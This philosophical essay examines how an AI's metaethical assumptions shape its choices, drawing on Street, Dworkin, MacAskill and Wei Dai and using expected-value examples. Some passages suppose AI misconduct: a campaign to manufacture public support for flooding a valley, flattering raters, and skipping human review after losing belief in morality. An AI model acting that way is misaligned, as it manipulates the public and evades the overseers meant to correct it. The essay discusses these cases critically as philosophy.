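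Suppose the AI plans to flood a valley to make a reservoir, and 70% of people are against it. It could drop the plan, or run an advertising campaign that raises support to 70%. On the preference view, flooding the valley is wrong before the campaign and right afterwards. An AI acting on this view would treat the campaign as a routine step in getting the reservoir built.

Street (2006) points out in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that more refined theories can have a similar feature. On Railton's account of what is good for a person, a long life is good for Ann if she would want to want it when fully informed. If her attitudes changed enough, it would stop being good for her. Requiring full information rules out desires that depend on misleading advertisements, but it does not rule out every change in what she cares about.

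Developers could block the campaign by defining "right" as what people preferred in 2026, but the AI would then preserve whatever those people got wrong. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) compares this to the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share their values. The essay quotes Evan Williams, who doubts that anyone can name a past society that avoided oppressive discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture. It would be suspicious if ours were the first to have made no terrible moral mistakes. An AI with the 2026 definition couldn't share this suspicion, because by that definition people in 2026 could not have been wrong about what is right.

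Developers can answer that they are following people's preferences as a policy, without claiming that preferences determine what is right. A civil servant can likewise carry out what the voters chose without believing that votes make policies right. This is a good answer, and it removes much of the danger if the AI keeps "people prefer this" separate from "this is right". But the policy needs exceptions, for instance for preferences that the AI's own advertising produced, and somebody has to think about when preferences deserve to count, because the preferences alone can't settle which exceptions to make.

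### Error and disagreement

How an AI should respond to disagreement depends on whether anybody is wrong. If ten engineers report different heights for a river, most of them have made small errors, so the AI can take an average. But ten residents who want different colours for a park bench haven't made any errors, so the AI can look for a compromise instead. Moral disagreements might resemble either case, and an AI that treats moral views only as facts about the people who hold them can't tell which.

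Suppose the river floods a town and the AI has to share out the relief money. If 80% of the residents think newcomers should get half a share and 20% think they should get a full one, the average answer is 60% of a share. That may be a decent compromise if the disagreement is like the one over the bench. But if the majority is prejudiced, 60% is still unjust, though slightly less so than the half share the majority wanted.

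Street notes that people have a deep tendency to treat others worse for belonging to an out-group, and that more and more people think group membership doesn't justify this. The AI could record this change of opinion but couldn't count it as progress. If the majority sets the standard, the first people to oppose slavery were wrong until enough others agreed.

The AI might instead announce that there is no right answer. Harvard Political Review's *Grasping at the Grail*, a review of a book by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, explains why he would object. People can say they are uncertain without giving an argument, but the claim that there is no right answer needs an argument in its favor, and disagreement about the relief money isn't enough.

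An AI can catch many moral errors without metaethics. It might find that the residents wrongly believe newcomers pay no local taxes, or that they demanded full shares when they were newcomers somewhere else. These checks work on almost any metaethical theory, including anti-realist ones. Street describes a constructivist view on which a person's reasons depend on what she would judge in reflective equilibrium, the state in which her judgments fit together after reflection. She can be wrong about her reasons today, even though the truth about them depends on her own attitudes.

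Metaethics matters more when checking for inconsistency and factual error doesn't settle a moral dispute. Street imagines two communities whose uses of "good" track different natural facts. On some theories, each community is right in its own sense of the word, so they don't actually disagree. On a realist theory, they disagree about one thing and at least one of them is wrong. If both are consistent and well informed, learning more about the situation won't show the AI which theory is right. But its response should depend on which one is, since it makes sense to negotiate if neither community is wrong and to keep investigating if at least one is.

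### The value of finding out

An AI that is certain of the preference view also has no reason to do any moral inquiry beyond more polling. To see the possible harm, suppose it has to choose between two acts. Act A gives people exactly what they now want. It is worth 10 if the preference view is true, but −100 if the true view is a rival on which the act is terribly wrong. Act B is a cautious alternative worth 5 on both views.

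An AI that is certain of the preference view picks A. Another AI gives the preference view a probability of 0.6 and the rival view 0.4, and it can give up 1 unit of value to find out which view is true before it acts.

| | If the preference view is true | If the rival view is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do A | 10 | −100 | −34 |
| Do B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Find out, then choose | 9 | 4 | 7 |

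The expected value of A is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-100) = -34$. If the AI first finds out whether the preference view is true, it does A if it is and B if it isn't. The expected value is then $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$, or 7 after subtracting 1 for the inquiry. The AI that is certain would regard the inquiry as a waste of 1, because it thinks it already knows the result.

Most of the benefit comes from doubt. The uncertain AI expects to gain 39 by switching from A to B, and only another 2 by finding out which view is true. A small doubt is enough to justify the switch. If $p$ is the probability of the preference view, A is worth $110p - 100$, which is more than 5 only when $p$ is above about 0.955.

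The example also assumes that the inquiry always gives the right answer. If it were right only 80% of the time, a result in favour of the preference view would raise the AI's confidence from 60% to about 86%. That is still too low to risk A, so the AI would do B whatever the result and the inquiry would be wasted. To be worth its cost, the inquiry would have to be right about 96% of the time, and nothing in the history of metaethics suggests that anyone can manage this. So these numbers support being unsure about metaethics more strongly than they support doing research in it. (Research might still pay if it turned up a third act that did well on both views.)

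A more basic problem is that the calculation adds up values from different moral views as if they shared a unit. On the preference view, A is twice as good as B, and on the rival view, A is much worse than B. Neither view determines how its points compare with the other's. If we divide all the rival view's numbers by 100, its ranking of the acts and the proportions between them stay the same. But A is now worth 5.6 overall and B only 3.02, so the uncertain AI picks A. It switches from B to A once the rival view's points count for less than a fourteenth of what the table assumes.

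People dispute whether any fact settles the exchange rate. The two views measure different things, perhaps satisfied wishes and violated rights, and a view on which rights are absolute may not yield finite numbers. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill, a philosopher who wrote his doctoral thesis on moral uncertainty, asks whether expected utility theory, the standard method for factual uncertainty, also works for moral uncertainty. He adds that philosophers have written very little about this in modern times, given its importance.

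One alternative is to decide by vote. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a parliament of moral theories if there are no moral facts, with seats in proportion to how many people would hold each theory after ideal reflection. An AI could instead allot seats by how probable it thinks each theory is. In a simple vote, the preference view would win by 60 to 40 and the AI would do A. This avoids the exchange rate but ignores how terrible A is on the minority view. If delegates for each view could bargain, the minority might get B by giving way on something else.

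Differences as large as the one between 10 and −100 aren't far-fetched. On one theory of population ethics, a population is better the more total welfare it contains. On another, adding a happy person makes things better only if that person's welfare is above some critical level. Bentham's Bulldog notes that the second theory's ideal world might have about 1% of the achievable value according to the first theory, while the first theory's ideal world might be actively bad according to the second. This dispute belongs to normative ethics, but a metaethical assumption can decide whether an AI investigates it. For example, an AI that assumes "right" just means what people now prefer can settle the dispute by surveying them.

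### New kinds of minds

Nearly all the examples of minds in the moral writing an AI learns from are people and animals. Those that want things usually also feel things, have bodies, and protest in some way when someone hurts them. So the AI can't tell from these examples which of these features makes it possible to harm someone.

The features may not occur together in new kinds of minds. Suppose the AI meets one program that has stable preferences but feels nothing, and another that feels a great deal but can't express it. If the AI judges by overall resemblance to humans, it will probably favor the talkative program, and it might never notice that it had made a choice.

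The right way to apply a word to new cases depends on what determines which things it refers to. "Gold" refers to a substance with a certain underlying nature, so people who called pyrite gold were wrong, and chemists can find out whether a new sample is gold. Whether a plant is a weed depends on what gardeners want, so they have to decide whether a new plant is one, and chemistry can't settle it for them. "Harm" might work like either word. A naturalist realist will probably think it is more like "gold", and a relativist will think it is more like "weed".

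MacAskill would be most likely to defend the view that goodness and badness are properties of experiences, and that people know about them by having those experiences. On that view, the program that feels nothing would have no welfare to harm, however much it wanted things. MacAskill also imagines a robot scientist that isn't conscious and writes what is meant to be a complete book of the world, but leaves out consciousness. When somebody points this out, the robot thinks the idea is insane. If he is right about value, an AI without feelings might leave out the badness of pain for the same reason.

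The preference view has a special difficulty with new minds. Suppose 10 million people shared a country with a billion digital minds like those in the operator's data centre. The people might choose to exclude the minds if only their own preferences counted, but the minds would easily outvote them if everyone's did. The preference view can't be used to decide whose preferences count, because a vote on that question would require deciding first who could vote.

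Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital and fears that people will neglect them as they neglect wild animals. Most people have never thought about the suffering of wild animals, let alone weighed it up and decided that it doesn't matter.

For minds that plainly suffer, this seems to be a problem for ethics and the philosophy of mind, not for metaethics, because nearly everyone already agrees that suffering matters. People who campaigned against cruelty to animals argued that animals suffer, and they didn't need a theory of how moral words get their meaning. An AI could argue about these digital minds in the same way. But people don't agree about the program that wants things and feels nothing. If they argue about it for long enough, they will have to ask whether there is an answer to discover or only a decision to make.

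### Where its moral judgments come from

An AI may also never ask whether the process that gave it its moral judgments had anything to do with their truth. Philosophers have asked this about human beings. Street's version is a "debunking" argument, meaning one that challenges a belief by explaining where it came from. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which things people value.
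2. A realist has to say either that this influence is unrelated to the moral truth or that it is related.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our judgments about value are probably wrong.
4. If it is related, our ancestors must have survived partly because they could grasp the truth about value, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realism can't account for the influence of natural selection.

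Natural selection indirectly shaped the judgments people now make on reflection by giving our ancestors basic tendencies, such as the pull a chimpanzee feels to protect its young. Almost everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring.

To support the third step, Street compares us with sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides decide their course. They might land there, but only by luck. A realist could reply that people can also reflect on their values, as sailors can steer. Street answers that we can only test some of our values against others, so if most of them are mistaken, the ones we use as tests are likely to be mistaken too.

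The fourth step compares two explanations of why thinking that we should care for our children helped our ancestors. On what Street calls the tracking account, it helped because it was true. On the "adaptive link" account, it helped because people who thought so looked after their children and therefore left more descendants. The second account is simpler, since it doesn't need moral truths. It is also clearer. Noticing a predator saves your life because the predator could eat you, but it is unclear how noticing a non-natural moral truth would help you survive. The second account can also explain why people are biased against out-groups, which the tracking account can't do if the bias is a mistake.

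Street rejects realism rather than our moral judgments, because anti-realists don't face this dilemma. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, it isn't mysterious that evolved attitudes are a guide to it.

The argument remains controversial, and Street herself makes it conditional on some speculative claims about evolution. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) holds that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's form of realism needs no tracking relation and so escapes Street's dilemma, but faces another version of it. Graber (2012), in *Medusa's Gaze Reflected*, also presents a Darwinian dilemma for anti-realists.

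The first step is even easier to defend for an AI. Training clearly shaped its moral judgments, since it had none before. The equivalent of the adaptive link account is that an AI says slavery is wrong because people often write that it is, and because developers reward answers that human raters like. This explanation holds whether or not slavery is wrong.

Unlike evolution, developers can aim at good moral judgment, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs could become much more virtuous than people for this reason. But developers can reward only what they take to be true, and their own judgments are a product of evolution and culture. Any doubts about human judgment therefore also apply to the AI's. The AI may also acquire new faults, such as a habit of flattering its raters.

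Training does track what people think about morality. If moral truth depends on human attitudes, a large body of human writing is an excellent source of evidence about it. If moral truth is independent of all attitudes, that writing is no more reliable than the people who wrote it. And if what is right for an agent depends on that agent's own attitudes, training created the standard by which the AI is right or wrong. So an AI can't tell how much the debunking argument threatens its moral beliefs without doing some metaethics.

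Developers can also run an experiment that nobody can run on evolution. They could train one copy of an AI on the writings of slaveholders and another on those of abolitionists. If each copy agreed with the writers it was trained on, this would show that its moral judgments depended on its training data. That alone wouldn't debunk them, since a copy trained only on flat-earth books would believe that the earth was flat, and this doesn't cast doubt on geography. But that copy could check its belief against satellite photographs, while the slaveholders' copy could check its moral judgments only against others that came from the same books. It would be more encouraging if both copies reached the same view after long reflection, although they might agree because of some other bias that their training shared.

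An AI that took the debunking argument seriously might become less sure of its judgments and have nothing to replace them with, because knowing that a source is unreliable doesn't supply a better one. According to the Harvard Political Review, Dworkin thinks the independence of morality defeats this kind of worry. You may think abortion is wrong, or permissible, only because of how your parents raised you, but that isn't a moral argument for changing your mind. Even so, becoming less sure can change an AI's choice. In the earlier example, an AI whose confidence in the preference view fell from 97% to 90% would switch from A to B.

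### If there are no moral facts

It may seem that only realists need to worry about any of this. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai describes a range of possibilities that helps to test this:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value. Most advanced civilisations discover them and end up with similar values.
2. There are such facts, and most intelligent beings can discover them and feel some motivation to act on them, but other parts of their minds influence them too.
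3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn a jumble of emotions, drives and intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There are no facts of that kind either, but each person who reflects for long enough settles on stable values.
5. Reflection doesn't settle. Where people end up may depend on whether they had a cup of coffee first, or on the order in which they met the arguments. There are still facts about what is rational.
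6. There are no normative facts at all, not even about what is rational.

Dai labels the first two realist. The other four all deny that there are facts about what everyone should value, but some of the blind spots remain:

| | Alternatives 1 and 2 | Alternatives 3 and 4 | Alternative 5 | Alternative 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming that right means what people now prefer | May be false | May differ from what people would value on reflection | One choice among many | One choice among many |
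| Confusing error with disagreement | People can be wrong about what everyone should value | People can be wrong about their own values | Few errors except about facts and means | No errors except about facts |
| Seeing no value in inquiry | Could miss what matters | Could miss what a person really values | Could miss that the result depends on the route | No standard by which this is a mistake |
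| Extending moral concepts carelessly | Could get it wrong | Could misjudge what a person's concern covers | Somebody has to decide | Somebody has to decide |
| Never asking about sources | The judgments may not track the facts | The training data may misrepresent the person | Little to track | Nothing to track |

An AI that serves people can therefore make most of these mistakes under the third and fourth alternatives as well. For example, Dai thinks there may be facts about how people should adjust their values when their picture of the world changes. Someone who cares about "people" and then learns that digital minds exist has to work out whether her concern extends to them. An AI that assumed it covered only humans could be wrong about her values, even if no values were right for everyone.

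If the fifth alternative is true and reflection can lead almost anywhere, an AI that helps someone reflect may effectively choose her values by deciding which arguments to show her first. An AI that assumed everyone's reflection settles in one place wouldn't notice how much power it had.

Only the sixth alternative makes all five blind spots harmless, in the sense that they would violate no standard. But an AI that had never considered the question would have no grounds for assuming the sixth is true. If the first is true, the AI might eventually correct its neglect, since advanced minds would tend to discover the facts, but it could do a great deal of damage before then.

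One commenter objected that Dai had picked six untestable hypotheses out of countless others. Another, with professional training in the subject, couldn't think of any others that differed significantly from those six. Dai doesn't claim to know which is true, and an AI that was equally unsure would have to take most of the possibilities in the table seriously.

### Managing without metaethics

Many decent people have never thought about metaethics. A nurse who stays late with a frightened patient doesn't need a theory of what makes this kind. If she can be good without one, it is hard to see why an AI with equally good habits couldn't be.

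Decent people have also owned slaves and cheered at executions, so good habits don't fully protect against doing wrong. But this doesn't show that those people needed metaethics, because reformers mostly relied on ordinary moral arguments, such as pointing out that slaves suffer as their owners would in their place. History supports the need for moral inquiry much more clearly than the need for metaethical inquiry.

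The comparison with the nurse works best for an AI that does a nurse's job. Her mistakes affect a few patients, and her colleagues may well correct her. An AI that governs a country might repeat the same mistake millions of times and shape the opinions of the people meant to correct it. It also has to face questions that the nurse can safely leave alone, including whether people's present values should bind their descendants.

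Dworkin's (1996) deeper objection, in *Objectivity and Truth*, is that there is nowhere outside morality from which to judge it. He calls philosophers who think otherwise "archimedean", after Archimedes, who needed a place to stand to move the earth. They claim they can reject objective moral truth without using any moral premise or taking sides in ordinary moral disputes.

Dworkin imagines an argument about abortion in a case of serious fetal abnormality to show that such sceptics do take sides. One person says that abortion is forbidden and another says that it is required. A third says that it is permissible but not required, so it would be wrong to interfere with the decision on moral grounds. Then a philosopher says that they are all mistaken, because moral judgments can't be true or false. In practice, this view has the same implication as the third person's, that nobody should demand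 or oppose the abortion on moral grounds. Dworkin concludes that the philosopher has taken a side.

He is equally suspicious of treating "genocide is wrong" as a moral claim but "it is objectively true that genocide is wrong" as a metaphysical one. If the second sentence has its ordinary meaning, it expresses the same conviction as the first. If it has some special meaning, ordinary people don't believe it, and denying it doesn't threaten what they do believe.

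If Dworkin is right, an AI could find many of its blind spots by doing ethics well. The view that "right" means "what people now prefer" implies that genocide would be right if enough people wanted it. An AI with ordinary moral convictions could reject the view for that reason alone. It could also use moral arguments to decide whether newcomers deserve a full share of relief money and whether the program that feels nothing has rights.

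Dworkin's account moves the questions of metaethics into ethics, where an AI still has to answer them. It therefore helps an AI that ignores the academic subject but not one that ignores the questions. For Dworkin, "there is no moral truth" is a claim with consequences for action, so an AI that picked it up from its training data as harmless background would have taken a moral position without noticing.

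It isn't clear that ethics can answer all of them. McPherson argues in *Against Quietist Normative Realism* that realists who try to avoid metaphysics still have to explain what distinguishes the correct normative system from its rivals. His main target is Scanlon, but Dworkin faces a similar demand. An AI might follow a moral code on which only its operator's interests count, defend each part of the code by appealing to other parts, and call the whole code objectively true. Dworkin can reply that the code is wicked. If he thinks no further answer is possible or necessary, the only difference between his position and the AI's is that one of them is right.

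### The risks of inquiry

An AI that studied metaethics could come to believe that nothing matters, so it might be safer if it avoided the subject. MacAskill gives about a 50% chance to nihilism, which extends error theory to every claim about what is good or what anyone ought to do, but he thinks we can ignore it when making decisions. If nihilism is true, no choice is worse than any other, so we lose nothing by acting as if it were false.

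The choice between deleting and archiving the minds worked the same way. A higher probability of no moral truth lowered both totals but left archiving ahead. But if an AI became certain of nihilism, every option would be worth zero, so its moral reasoning would favour none of them and any other drives it had would determine what it did. That might be harmless in an AI with kind habits, but it would be alarming in one whose good behaviour depended on believing that morality was real.

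An AI could also make the opposite mistake and stake everything on realism. Carlsmith rejects what he calls "the realist's wager", in which people who find non-naturalist realism improbable still act as if it were true, because they think almost nothing would matter if it were false.

Suppose an AI is 99% sure that what matters depends on what people care about, and gives moral realism the remaining 1%. It assumes that the stakes are a thousand times higher if realism is true. An act scores +1 on its best guess about what morality requires if realism is true, and −5 by what people care about. The expected value is $0.01 \times 1{,}000 - 0.99 \times 5 = 5.05$, so the AI goes ahead, even though the act harms people by the standard it is almost sure is correct.

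The wager resembles MacAskill's argument about nihilism but is much riskier. Nothing matters according to nihilism, so we can ignore it without acting badly by its standards. If we ignore a view on which people's concerns matter, we may act very badly by that view's standards. The AI has also made up the factor of a thousand, which serves as an exchange rate between views.

Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* adds that a wager makes sense only if the possibility being bet on makes sense. A tiny chance of doing infinitely more good than anything else could do is no reason to pray to an all-good square circle, because there can be no square circles. Some anti-realists think the idea of non-natural moral facts is just as confused. An AI would have to decide that they were wrong before accepting the wager, and deciding that requires metaethics.

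Developers could reduce these risks by dividing the work among several systems, or by requiring people or other AIs to examine an AI's conclusions before it acts on them. Bentham's Bulldog wants morally reflective AIs to make most high-stakes decisions eventually, but would first have people test them on low-stakes ones, such as running a company. Such a review would work only if the AI's conclusions didn't change its motives straight away, because an AI that had stopped believing in morality might see no reason to wait for the review.
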